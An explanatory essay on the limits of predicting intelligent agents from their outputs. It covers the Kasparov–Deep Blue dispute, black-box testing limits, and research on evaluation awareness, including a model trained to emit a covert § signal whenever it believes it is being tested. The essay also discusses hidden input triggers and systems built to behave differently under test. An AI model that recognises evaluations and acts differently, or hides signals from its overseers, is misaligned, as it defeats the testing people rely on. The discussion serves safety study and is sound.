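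Readers of Yudkowsky's essays have questioned how special it is to be able to predict an outcome but not the moves that lead to it. One comment on *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that if your opponent moves completely at random, you can't easily predict each move, but you can easily predict that you will win. Another reader, in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, made a similar point about coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses will almost certainly give between 450 and 550 heads.

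These examples show that unpredictable steps with a predictable result aren't a sign of intelligence. But a commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* used a pinball machine to explain how Kasparov's play is different. Someone who knows the odds of every bounce can work out that the ball will end up at the bottom, but an onlooker who gives odds to each of Kasparov's moves can't work out from those odds alone that he will win. The onlooker also has to know that he is trying to win and is good at it.

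### What the argument leaves possible

Yudkowsky's argument rules out only the ability to predict every move, without help, in time to play it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the condition "without machine aid". A reader objected there that one could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its computations on paper. That is correct, but it would take the 719 years or more. A second Deep Blue could predict the moves in minutes, provided that differences in timing didn't lead the two machines to different moves. It would also let its operator play as well as Deep Blue, as the third premise requires.

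The argument also doesn't rule out predicting some of the moves, or even most of them. If a king is in check and has only one legal way out, a beginner can predict the next move. Deep Blue's makers could often look up its opening moves, because grandmasters working with them had chosen moves by hand for about 4,000 positions. But an onlooker who can predict 90% of a strong player's moves has only about a 1.5% chance of getting 40 in a row right, if the errors are independent, and one bad mistake is often enough to lose a game. A person can therefore predict most of Deep Blue's moves and still play much worse than it does.

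Arbital accepts that the argument may fail for games simple enough that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Chess endings with up to seven pieces are a less clear case. Computers have worked out perfect play for all of them, but the tables fill 140 terabytes, and even a grandmaster may be unable to predict the moves without looking them up. In 1978 Ken Thompson, who had tabulated the ending of king and queen against king and rook for his program Belle, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the computer. Players had always assumed that the defender must keep the rook close to the king, but Belle often moved it far away, following its tables. Browne failed at his first attempt. After much study he tried again and captured the rook on move 50, the last one allowed.

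Being the stronger player does not guarantee that you can predict a weaker one's moves. Regan reports that phones reached championship strength within several years of Deep Blue's retirement, but a modern chess program used to guess Deep Blue's moves will be wrong wherever it finds a better one. A program can also be unpredictable without being good at anything. If it chose its moves using the last digit of an enormous, pointless calculation, it would play terribly, but nobody could predict its moves without doing the calculation. Deep Blue was hard to predict both because it calculated so much and because it played so well, and Yudkowsky's argument covers only the second reason.

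### Dennett's three stances

The first difficulty appeared long before machines could beat champions. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to explain three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the **physical stance**, one starts with the actual state of the object and applies the laws of nature. In principle, someone could trace the electricity through the whole computer until it printed a move. In practice, people use this stance mostly for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer standing in flood water won't work.
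- From the **design stance**, one assumes that each part will do its job, and works out what follows. This is how we know that a typewriter's bell will ring near the end of a line. For the chess computer it means following the program, and the prediction will be right unless something breaks.
- From the **intentional stance**, one assumes that the computer has certain information and goals and will act rationally on them. The prediction is then simply the best move.

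In the two-move example, the design stance means finding the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 9 and applying the rule. The intentional stance means studying the board and asking whether A or B is better. The physical stance would require knowing the voltages in the chips.

Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Yet these machines were not strong players by later standards. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He played one of the leading programs in 1978, and it scored only 1½ points out of 6. Levy was the better player, but he still couldn't have worked out the program's moves by following its code at the board.

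Dennett thought the person's best hope was to look for the strongest move and assume that the computer would find it too. He acknowledged that this prediction can fail if the machine's design has a weakness, if several moves are about equally good, or if the person is "not so good as the computer" at finding the best move. Yudkowsky made a point close to the last of these 37 years later, in *Belief in Intelligence*. Someone using the intentional stance against a much stronger machine can still reliably predict who will win, but often can't predict the next move.

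Dennett wasn't claiming that the computer really has beliefs and desires. A person who talks instead about its "information store" and "goal specifications" will make the same predictions. People can also switch between stances, using the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine. Dennett wrote that someone who refuses to take the intentional stance can always "accept its checkmates", meaning that they will lose to the computer.

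The intentional stance can also be the wrong one. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, reprints a conversation in which a woman says that her boyfriend made her come there. Later she answers "Bullies" to a question about what else her father brings to mind, and ELIZA's next question is whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program produced this perceptive-sounding question by going back to an earlier phrase that had followed the word "my", as it did when nothing in the script fitted what a person had typed. Many people believed that ELIZA understood them, but anyone who had read the script could predict its replies much better than they could, because the program did so little calculation.

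### Wiener and Samuel

Eleven years before Dennett's paper, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether a machine can go beyond what its makers foresee. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts).

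Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, rejecting the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He added that some machines already did this, and that it could make them dangerous as well as effective. His main evidence was checkers programs that learned. A simple program scores positions with fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. A learning program also uses its past games to find the weights that best separate wins from losses, then plays with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it, although it was still clumsy in the endgame.

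In the two-move example, the programmer of a fixed minimax player wrote the formula that determines a position's value, but doesn't know whether that value will be 2 or 4. In a learning program, the formula also changes with experience.

Wiener allowed that people might always be able to work out, sooner or later, what such a machine was doing. He worried that this might take at least as long as the machine's own operation, or even generations, so that people would understand it too late to prevent the damage. He compared this to a driver who learns of the danger only when the car has already hit a wall. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

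Samuel replied in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He argued that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion.

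Samuel was right that the rules came from him, including the rules for learning, but they had consequences he hadn't worked out. Machines had surprised Turing in the same way, and no magic was involved. If Samuel's program could beat him, then by Yudkowsky's argument he could not have predicted all its moves, even though he had written every instruction. Wiener had the better case on foresight. His warning didn't depend on whether a machine can have a will of its own, since a machine can do harm by following its rules exactly.

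Good (1962) recalled that people at computing conferences used to repeat that a computer only follows its program, unless it breaks down. Good thought the saying had been useful for beginners but was becoming tiresome now that computers played draughts and proved theorems.

Samuel didn't change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), a comment on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation almost paranoid and his fears largely unjustified. He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he thought they would always be severely limited. Samuel was judging how much harm computers had done by 1981, which doesn't show that their makers could foresee what the machines would do.

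Weizenbaum went further than Wiener in "Incomprehensible Programs", a chapter of a 1976 book. As Grabiner summarises it, he argued that a programmer can get a program to work by trial and error without thoroughly understanding how it works. Unlike Deep Blue's makers, someone who writes such a program may not be able to state the procedure it follows.

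## What could Kasparov tell about Deep Blue from its moves?

Kasparov and Deep Blue played six games in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so the machine won 3½ to 2½. By the third game he was suggesting that a person had chosen some of its moves. He had never seen the program, and IBM would not show him the machine's record of its calculations during the match, so he had to judge it by its moves and how long each one took.

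### What IBM kept back

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. IBM's team then spent over a year improving it in secret. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that before the rematch, outsiders knew only that IBM had remade the chess chips and that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was working full-time on the program's chess knowledge.

Kasparov could have prepared for a human challenger by studying years of published games, but IBM gave him no games by the new version of Deep Blue. Hsu, who designed the chips, defended this in a talk that Price (1998) wrote up for an Internet newsgroup in *Deep Blue*. Hsu said the team had refused any request that would have made Kasparov a "laughingstock" if he had made it to a human contender for the world title, and that no contender hands over his practice games. Price found this the strangest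 argument in the talk, because IBM had used Kasparov's own games to prepare the machine's openings. IBM also had few normal games to release, because Benjamin had mostly played a smaller version of the machine, taking back moves until he found a weakness for the programmers to remove.

The rules let IBM change the program between games, so what Kasparov learned from one game might not hold in the next. IBM was both his opponent and the match's sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that it paid all the supposedly impartial people involved, though they don't question anyone's honesty. Kasparov had agreed to all this, and in Sports Illustrated's *Tangled Up in Blue* (1997) he called it his biggest mistake.

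People had therefore legally shaped the machine's play before every game. This may have decided the last game, in which Kasparov made a pawn move that was known to invite a knight sacrifice. In a later remark quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he said he had expected Deep Blue to retreat because machines didn't give up a piece without a concrete return. It took the pawn at once, and he concluded that someone had already put the move into its opening book. (In 1997 his spokesman had said that he played two moves in the wrong order.) He resigned after 19 moves. If his later account is right, he may have understood how computers play and still made the wrong prediction, because a person had chosen the move in advance. He alleged something different about game 2, that somebody had helped the machine during play.

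### A rook move in game 1

Chess players letter the columns of the board a to h and number the rows 1 to 8. Rd1 means a rook moves to the square d1. Q stands for queen and B for bishop, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. Three dots after the move number mark a move by Black.

Deep Blue had the black pieces in game 1 and was clearly losing when it played 44...Rd1. Kasparov pushed a pawn to within one square of becoming a queen, and the IBM team resigned. Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, another of the machine's designers, told Nate Silver, the author of *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that a bug had produced the rook move. Campbell said on UALR Public Radio (2014) that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as much as possible, but switched at the last second to a completely different one. A report from The Verge carried by MacSurfer gives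 a slightly different account, in which the machine failed to select a move and fell back on choosing one at random.

According to a 2017 article in The Conversation, Kasparov mistook the random move for a deeper strategy. That would have been an easy mistake. In the analysis that accompanies ChessBase's documentary *The Man vs. The Machine*, the natural alternative, a rook check on f5, also ends with White promoting a pawn to a queen. Someone who sees only 44...Rd1 can't tell whether the program malfunctioned or calculated that the better-looking move loses too.

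There is no strong reason to doubt Campbell's account of the bug, although he gave it long afterwards. The popular claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match is much weaker. Schaeffer and Plaat saw an exuberant Kasparov after game 1 and thought the machine had played exactly as he expected. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, quotes Kasparov as saying after the match that he had been sure the computer would make certain kinds of mistakes, and that in game 1 it did. He said his troubles began in game 2.

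Some of the press also confused the two games. In a 2012 Wired article, Klint Finley illustrated the bug with grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's remark about an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Seirawan can't have meant move 44 of game 1, because Deep Blue was far behind at that point.

### Two pawns declined and a draw missed

He was almost certainly talking about game 2, in which Deep Blue had White. After 35 moves the material was level, but Black's pieces had very little room. White's queen could go to b6 and begin taking pawns. The grandmaster John Nunn analysed this line at the time, and Albert Silver's *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) reprints his notes. In them, White soon wins two pawns, but Black pushes his e-pawn, gets his queen to e5 and has real threats. Fritz and Hiarcs, the home programs Nunn mentions, took the pawns at once.

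Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5, an exchange of pawns, and then 37.Be4, which put a bishop in front of the e-pawn and left Black with no prospect of active play. Nunn wondered whether the machine had rejected the pawns after very deep analysis or whether there was "some subtle programming involved". Kasparov had based his whole approach on the usual weaknesses of computers, including their tendency to take material too readily. In an essay for *Time* he wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

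On move 45 Deep Blue moved a rook to a6, and Kasparov resigned. He could have played 45...Qe3, which threatens a draw by perpetual check, a series of checks that the other side can't escape. Someone posted this on an Internet newsgroup the same day. His assistants told him at lunch the next day, and by Schaeffer and Plaat's account he thought for five minutes before admitting that he had missed it. The draw may not have been completely forced, but Kasparov had a good chance of saving the game. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, reports that the modern program Komodo gave White only a small edge after 45...Qe3, though a reader replied that with best play White would keep an extra pawn.

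### Kasparov's inference

After game 3, someone asked Kasparov whether he suspected human intervention. He answered by recalling the illegal goal that Maradona scored against England in 1986 and credited to "the hand of God", as Chabris, in *Brave New Chess World*, reports. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, and computers don't play such moves.
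2. A machine that was good enough to find it would not overlook a simple perpetual check.
3. Deep Blue did overlook one, eight moves later.
4. So the machine probably didn't find 37.Be4 by itself.

Kasparov had already lost half a point because of the second premise. Weber reports that Kasparov said he missed the draw because he thought the machine had played too brilliantly to have allowed one. He was taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance when he assumed that a very strong player would have made the best move, so he didn't check. When he learned that the machine had blundered, he kept the assumption and concluded that it must have had help earlier. He could have concluded instead that a machine can be much better at one kind of decision than at another.

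The first premise is also doubtful. A reader of Albert Silver's 2015 article thought 37.Be4 was a completely natural move for any reasonably strong human player, since the threat from Black's e-pawn is easy to sense. If so, the move is less remarkable as chess, but this doesn't help to clear IBM, because a human helper wouldn't have needed to be a world-class player to suggest it.

### The programmers' answer

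Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on game-playing programs, and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who programmed chess. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4, five times its normal allowance. It had first rated Qb6 as the best move, but Qb6 "failed low", meaning that its value dropped below the expected range as the program looked further ahead. The program therefore spent extra time searching for something better. The search went deep enough to find the trouble Black could cause after losing his pawns, but the perpetual check was a few moves too deep.

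The log for move 45, printed by Albert Silver, fits this. In a little over three minutes, Deep Blue searched to a nominal depth of 12 single moves, with some lines going deeper. It rated White about 1.6 pawns ahead and predicted that Kasparov would exchange queens. It had not found the draw with 45...Qe3. A 2006 comment on the Chessgames page *Deep Blue* invited readers to try the position on the strongest PC programs of the day, which still couldn't find the draw as quickly as Deep Blue would have needed to.

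So a single program could well have played both moves. How difficult a move is for a program depends on how many moves ahead the consequences appear and on what its evaluation counts, so it need not match how difficult the move is for a grandmaster. Schaeffer and Plaat add that Kasparov missed the draw too, so it may not have been so easy to find.

IBM had worked on the kind of judgement that surprised Kasparov. Benjamin explained one example in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article published a week after the match. When an exchange of pawns would open a column for one of its rooks, Deep Blue always made the exchange too early. The team changed the program to give credit for the rook's position before the column opened, so Deep Blue could delay the exchange without losing that credit. In game 2 it had both rooks on the a-column by move 25 and didn't open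 it until move 36. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu mentioned this game as an example of the new rule. The rule explains why Deep Blue waited to open the column, but not why it turned down Qb6.

Hsu told Price that Deep Blue had rejected Qb6 at the last minute and that he didn't know why either. He had been curious during the game, but the rules didn't allow him to use the terminal to find out. His account also suggests that Schaeffer and Plaat, who were writing soon after the match, may have conflated two moves. They connect the failure of Qb6 with 37.Be4 and 15 minutes of computation, while Hsu connects it with the choice of 36.axb5. Lar Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, reads the published log as showing that the machine spent almost 7 minutes on that move. It had enough time to do so, since the log shows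 85 minutes left after move 26 for the next 14 moves.

### The printouts

Kasparov told the New York Times, "I have to imagine human interference, or I want to see an explanation." He wanted to see Deep Blue's log, not just an account of how a machine might have played as it did. The log listed the moves the machine had considered, how deeply it had searched them and how it had valued them.

Accounts of when IBM released the logs contradict one another, mostly because they refer to different releases:

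- **During the match.** After Kasparov voiced his suspicions, IBM agreed to seal each day's printouts but didn't promise that he would ever get them, according to Fine, in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*. Chabris reports that after game 5, on 10 May, Kasparov stayed behind in the playing room and demanded that the arbiter seal the logs so that he could examine them later.
- **11 May 1997.** C.J. Tan, the leader of the IBM team, said after the last game that the logs would be published in appropriate journals in the near future.
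- **Later that month.** IBM gave Kasparov the log of game 2. His spokesman said that it lacked the information they needed. In *Time*'s issue of 26 May, Kasparov, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, wrote that he still didn't have the complete printouts.
- **October 1997.** Amir Ban posted an analysis of move 36 on a computer-chess forum. He must have seen at least part of the game 2 printouts by the time of Hsu's talk the next spring, since Price asked Hsu about Ban's reading of them. (Hsu thought that Ban didn't know how to read them.)
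- **2000.** IBM put the complete logs of all six games on its website, according to Albert Silver. Mader likewise puts their release about three years after IBM dismantled the machine.

In comments under Silver's 2015 article, Benjamin insisted that Kasparov had seen the logs immediately after the match and said he had received copies himself in 1997. Other readers repeated Kasparov's complaint that IBM kept promising the logs without producing them. Both accounts can be true if Kasparov had one game's log in May 1997 and had to wait three years for the rest. IBM did not destroy the logs, though another reader claimed it had.

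IBM's secrecy invited suspicion. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, where the project began, told Fine that it was highly unusual for something IBM called research. Benjamin put it down to indifference. He said IBM had nothing to gain from another match and asked why it should have to prove a negative. The secrecy is weak evidence of cheating, because IBM would have wanted to hide its preparation from an opponent whether or not it had cheated. It had less reason to withhold the logs once it had decided not to play again.

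### How much the logs can prove

Benjamin says the log shows that Deep Blue preferred each move just before playing it. If the logs are genuine, nobody overruled the program in game 2, and Kasparov was wrong. A sceptical reader replied that IBM could easily have added the relevant lines before printing. There is no sign that it did, but IBM had kept the logs for three years, and reading them is not enough to rule out tampering. The sealed printouts could have answered this objection if somebody independent had kept them and compared them with what IBM later published.

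The logs also contain less information than Kasparov hoped. Hsu told Price that they were fairly basic, because there was no way to record what all the chess chips were doing. They can show that Deep Blue came to rate 36.axb5 above Qb6, but not what the chips found that lowered Qb6's score. Even a complete and unaltered log would therefore have been more useful for checking whether a human interfered than for explaining why Deep Blue chose the move.

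A witness in the machine room could have told better than anyone reading logs whether somebody had typed in a move. One of IBM's angriest critics in the newsgroup discussion of Price's report mentions that Ken Thompson, Belle's creator, had sat at the terminal to watch. An expert observer from outside the team is more naturally seen as a safeguard, though the critic found his presence suspicious. The official appeals committee concluded that there had been no cheating, as did almost all independent observers, according to Chabris.

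### Asking other programs

Within days, Kasparov's side also tested whether another program, Fritz, would choose the same moves. His computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, told the New York Times that Fritz, which was about 1,000 times less powerful, matched 80% of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so and most of the others after six to eight hours. Even with substantial hints, it never found about 1%, which would be two or three of the 260 moves Deep Blue made in the match. Friedel concluded that there was something special in Deep Blue's programming, which he wanted for Fritz, and he didn't accuse anyone.

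Nine years later Mader gave the position before move 36 to two of the best programs for home computers and left them running for a day or two. Albert Silver published results from newer programs in 2015.

| Program | Time on the move | Positions searched | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | about 7 minutes | about 55 billion (Mader's estimate) | 36.axb5 |
| Fritz 9 (2006) | 21 hours | 75 billion | 36.Qb6 |
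| Deep Shredder 9 (2006) | 47 hours | 66 billion | 36.Qb6 |
| Komodo 8 (2015) | 2¼ minutes | 0.7 billion | 36.axb5 |

Mader found his result odd. Both programs had searched at least as many positions as Deep Blue, and he assumed that they evaluated positions better, yet Shredder ranked Deep Blue's move second and Fritz ranked it fourth. His figures do give some support to IBM, because both programs scored Qb6 lower the longer they ran. Fritz's score fell from 2 pawns after 37 seconds to about 1 by the end, and Shredder's fell from 1.39 to 0.52. Schaeffer and Plaat described this kind of drop in Deep Blue.

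By 2015 Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6 all chose 36.axb5, and Komodo needed to search only about an eightieth of the positions that Mader attributes to Deep Blue. But Komodo also found that White keeps a strong advantage after 36.Qb6 if it continues with Be4 instead of taking pawns. Programs can easily choose differently between two moves this close in strength, so Mader's failure to reproduce 36.axb5 is much less suspicious than it looked.

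The later programs show that a machine would play like this, but not that the 1997 machine did. As several of Silver's readers objected, engines had improved enormously in 18 years. Also, 36.axb5 is a good move, so a strong program and a grandmaster helping IBM would both be likely to choose it, and one would expect Komodo to agree in either case.

### The rerun that never happened

The obvious test was to set up the position on Deep Blue again, with independent observers present, and let it choose a move. IBM never gave such a demonstration. In October 1997, *Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reported that the company had refused a rematch and moved the machine to work on finance, investment and medical data. *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* (Quah, 2000), however, reported that Hsu had published an open letter saying there would be no third match because Kasparov had in effect backed out of his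 own challenge. IBM had dismantled the machine by then.

A rerun would have needed the version of the program that played game 2, since IBM could change the program between games, and preferably the same memory contents. Even then, Deep Blue might not have repeated the move. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe it as a massively parallel system, and differences in timing among its processors could have changed which lines it examined. Robert Hyatt, a chess programmer who took part in the discussion of Price's report, mentioned non-reproducible results as a familiar problem in testing parallel programs.

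Repeating the test many times would have been more useful than a single rerun, since Deep Blue playing Qb6 once would not have shown that anyone cheated in 1997. If the machine had chosen 36.axb5 in even a few runs, Kasparov could no longer have argued that the move was beyond it. His suspicion would have looked much stronger if it had never chosen the move in a hundred runs with the right program. Kasparov's terms for a third match would have given him evidence of this sort in advance. He asked for the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent, with his representative in the room.

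Kasparov still held his grievance in 2005, when he gave a Harvard Business Review interview that the Chessprogramming wiki lists under the quotation "IBM committed a crime against science." But according to Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, he took back his conclusions about game 2 in a 2016 interview, saying he had analysed his own play and the computer's at length.

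## How much can outputs alone show?

Kasparov had six games from which to judge what was choosing Deep Blue's moves. Turing thought that far more evidence might not be enough, even with a very small program. In 1950 he described one that he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its reply to a number nobody had tried.

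Turing was answering the argument that people can't be machines because nobody can find the laws that govern their behaviour. He said that if observation could always uncover such laws, it should work on a simple machine within a reasonable time, such as a thousand years. At one reply every two seconds, a thousand years gives about 16 billion replies, which covers roughly one in 600,000 of the possible inputs.

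Turing offered this as a challenge, without proof, and his paper doesn't include the program. Cryptographers now design ciphers with much the same aim. Someone without the key should be unable to encrypt a new message, even after seeing millions of messages alongside their encrypted versions. No one has proved that any practical cipher achieves this, and a general proof that such ciphers exist would also show that P ≠ NP.

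### Moore's machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore of Bell Laboratories proved a limit on what outputs can show. His machines resemble Turing's wheel, but they can have any finite number of internal states. The experimenter can press a machine's buttons and watch its lamps but can't open it. Moore showed that after any experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs but can behave differently later.

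Suppose the experimenter presses buttons 1,000 times. A second machine could copy the first but also count the presses, and light the wrong lamp on press 1,001. The experiment can't show which of the two machines is in the box. A million presses wouldn't help, because the second machine would only need a bigger counter.

But a bigger counter needs more states, so it helps to know the maximum number of states, n, that the machine can have. If two machines with at most n states ever behave differently, they do so on some series of at most 2n − 1 inputs. Turing's wheel has three positions and a lever with two settings. An onlooker who can reset the wheel and knows it has at most three positions can therefore learn its behaviour completely by trying all 32 series of five lever settings.

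With 30 states, the same method would take 2<sup>59</sup> runs, or about 18,000 years at a million runs a second. Better-designed experiments are often much shorter, but some machines still require very long ones. For example, a combination lock with two buttons might open only after the right series of 29 presses and give no feedback until then. The lock needs only about 30 states, but opening it without the combination could take up to 537 million tries. An ordinary laptop has so many possible states that knowing their number doesn't help.

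Some programs work differently but always give the same outputs, such as a loop and a formula that both add up the numbers from 1 to n. You can predict the total without knowing which program is running, but you can't tell from the total which one produced it. Kasparov's question about Deep Blue was also about how outputs were produced, so the computer's moves alone couldn't answer it.

### One bad input in a trillion

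Consider a payment program that works perfectly except on one reference number:

```
read x
if x = 682417093355:  pay the wrong account
otherwise:  pay the right account
```

Suppose x can be any 40-bit number, which is as much information as five characters of text. There are 2<sup>40</sup> of these, or about 1.1 trillion. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about a one in 1.1 million chance of finding the bad one. The tester would need about 760 billion random tests to have an even chance, while someone who can read the code sees the problem in the second line.

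Trying every forty-bit number in order would take just under 13 days at a million tests a second. With ten characters instead of five, it would take about 38 billion years. Large AI models accept inputs many thousands of characters long, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them.

Good testers choose some inputs deliberately, such as zero, the largest allowed number, blank entries and anything that resembles an input that caused trouble before. This finds many accidental mistakes, because programmers tend to make them in the same places. It is much less likely to find a number that somebody picked to be hard to guess.

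### What 10,000 clean tests show

Testing can still give an upper limit on how often a program fails. If the program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

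After 10,000 clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. This means that if the true rate were 0.03% or more, a clean run of 10,000 would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the program is this reliable. That chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A limit of 0.03% may not be good enough, because a service that handles a million requests a day could fail on 300 of them and still be within it. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

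The rule applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. An inspector who takes 10,000 daytime taxi trips and finds every fare correct has learned nothing about whether the meter applies the night tariff properly. An inspector who repeats one trip 10,000 times learns little about any other trip. The owner may also have programmed the system to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

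In the payment example, a tester who saw no failures in a million tests would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below three in a million, since the real rate is one in 1.1 trillion. But this low rate doesn't protect against a thief who knows the number that triggers the failure, because the thief can make the program fail every time.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

People often judge a system's behaviour in one setting and then want to use it in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much the first setting can prove about the second. They start from Dennett's intentional stance and treat an AI system as an agent with beliefs and goals. Their assumptions are generous to the observer:

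- The agent behaves as if it had a model of causes and effects in the world. (It needn't contain anything that looks like one.)
- It always picks the decision that its model rates best for its goal, and the observer knows the goal and can measure how well each decision turns out.
- It is "grounded" in the original setting, meaning that its beliefs about what each decision leads to there are exactly right.
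- The observer has seen enough to know these effects too.

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best under any model that fits the evidence. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a particular level. Half of them do well on A, and all do well on B. Of the other 60%, a third do well on either treatment. B is better overall, so the AI chooses B.

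Now suppose that all the patients start taking a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to that particular level. Nothing changes for the 40% who were at that level already. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to A or B when their blood pressure is there, and the AI might believe anything about it:

| What the AI believes about the other 60% | Doing well on A | Doing well on B | B's advantage |
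|---|---|---|---|
| All do well on A, none on B | 20% + 60% = 80% | 40% + 0% = 40% | −0.4 |
| None do well on A, all on B | 20% + 0% = 20% | 40% + 60% = 100% | +0.8 |

In the AI's view, B's advantage over A could be as low as −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these lower bounds were above zero. Neither is, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable. The observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, even with perfect knowledge of its past behavior.

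The result would be different if the new setting were more like the old one. Suppose 90% of patients had been at that blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates. B would help at least 90% of all patients, while A could help at most 55% (45% plus the remaining 10%). So the AI would have to choose B whatever it believed about that 10%.

Real systems are unlikely to satisfy all these assumptions, and Bellot and colleagues calculated what happens when some of them fail. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure), the lower bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. The AI may also have learned to pursue a substitute that tends to go along with patients' health. If the substitute is present at least 90% of the time when a patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about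 how the substitute relates to health, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value, so past behaviour rules out nothing. The same happens if the AI learns that something about its setting has changed but the observer doesn't know what.

An incompetent agent is even harder to predict. The bounds depend on the agent choosing the best option according to its own model, at least when one option is clearly better. If it often fails to do that, the observer couldn't predict its actions even by knowing its beliefs. Competence matters here for the same reason it mattered when Yudkowsky forecast that Kasparov would win.

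Still, these results are about what an observer can prove, so they allow for every set of beliefs that fits the evidence, including some very odd ones. A doctor who knows how blood pressure affects the disease could reasonably think some of those beliefs are much more likely than others, and make a good guess about the AI's choice. The paper also shows that the bounds get tighter if the observer has watched the agent in several settings or knows something about how the causes are connected.

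### Models that recognise tests

If an AI model can tell a test from ordinary use, ordinary use is a new setting for it, however closely the testers imitate it. There is good evidence that models often can. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tests in which the model raised this without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone counting only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests.

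The higher figure has a weakness too, because a model that answers "yes, that was a test" may not have noticed until it was asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the models' internal activity instead, and found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models studied. But this shows only that the information is present, and a model may not use it.

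Donnelly and colleagues wanted a case where they would know, for each prompt, whether the model believed it was being tested. They took Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights are public, and trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests in its reasoning. When the researchers told the model that it belonged to this family, it put the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages.

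The difference makes sense because an exam question is easy to recognise. When the researchers told the model that it was taking a test, the figure for HarmBench rose to 94.3%. Anyone who didn't know about the invented documents would have seen only a stray symbol. The experiment shows that an output can carry information that most of its readers can't interpret. It doesn't show that commercial models send such signals, because the researchers produced this behaviour deliberately.

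The evidence is less clear on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Donnelly and colleagues review studies in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, and in which adding or removing such remarks changed how often a model acted covertly. But they also cite work on models with public weights in which adding or removing the remarks had small effects at most. A tester therefore can't tell from good behaviour alone whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test.

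### Models that exploit tests

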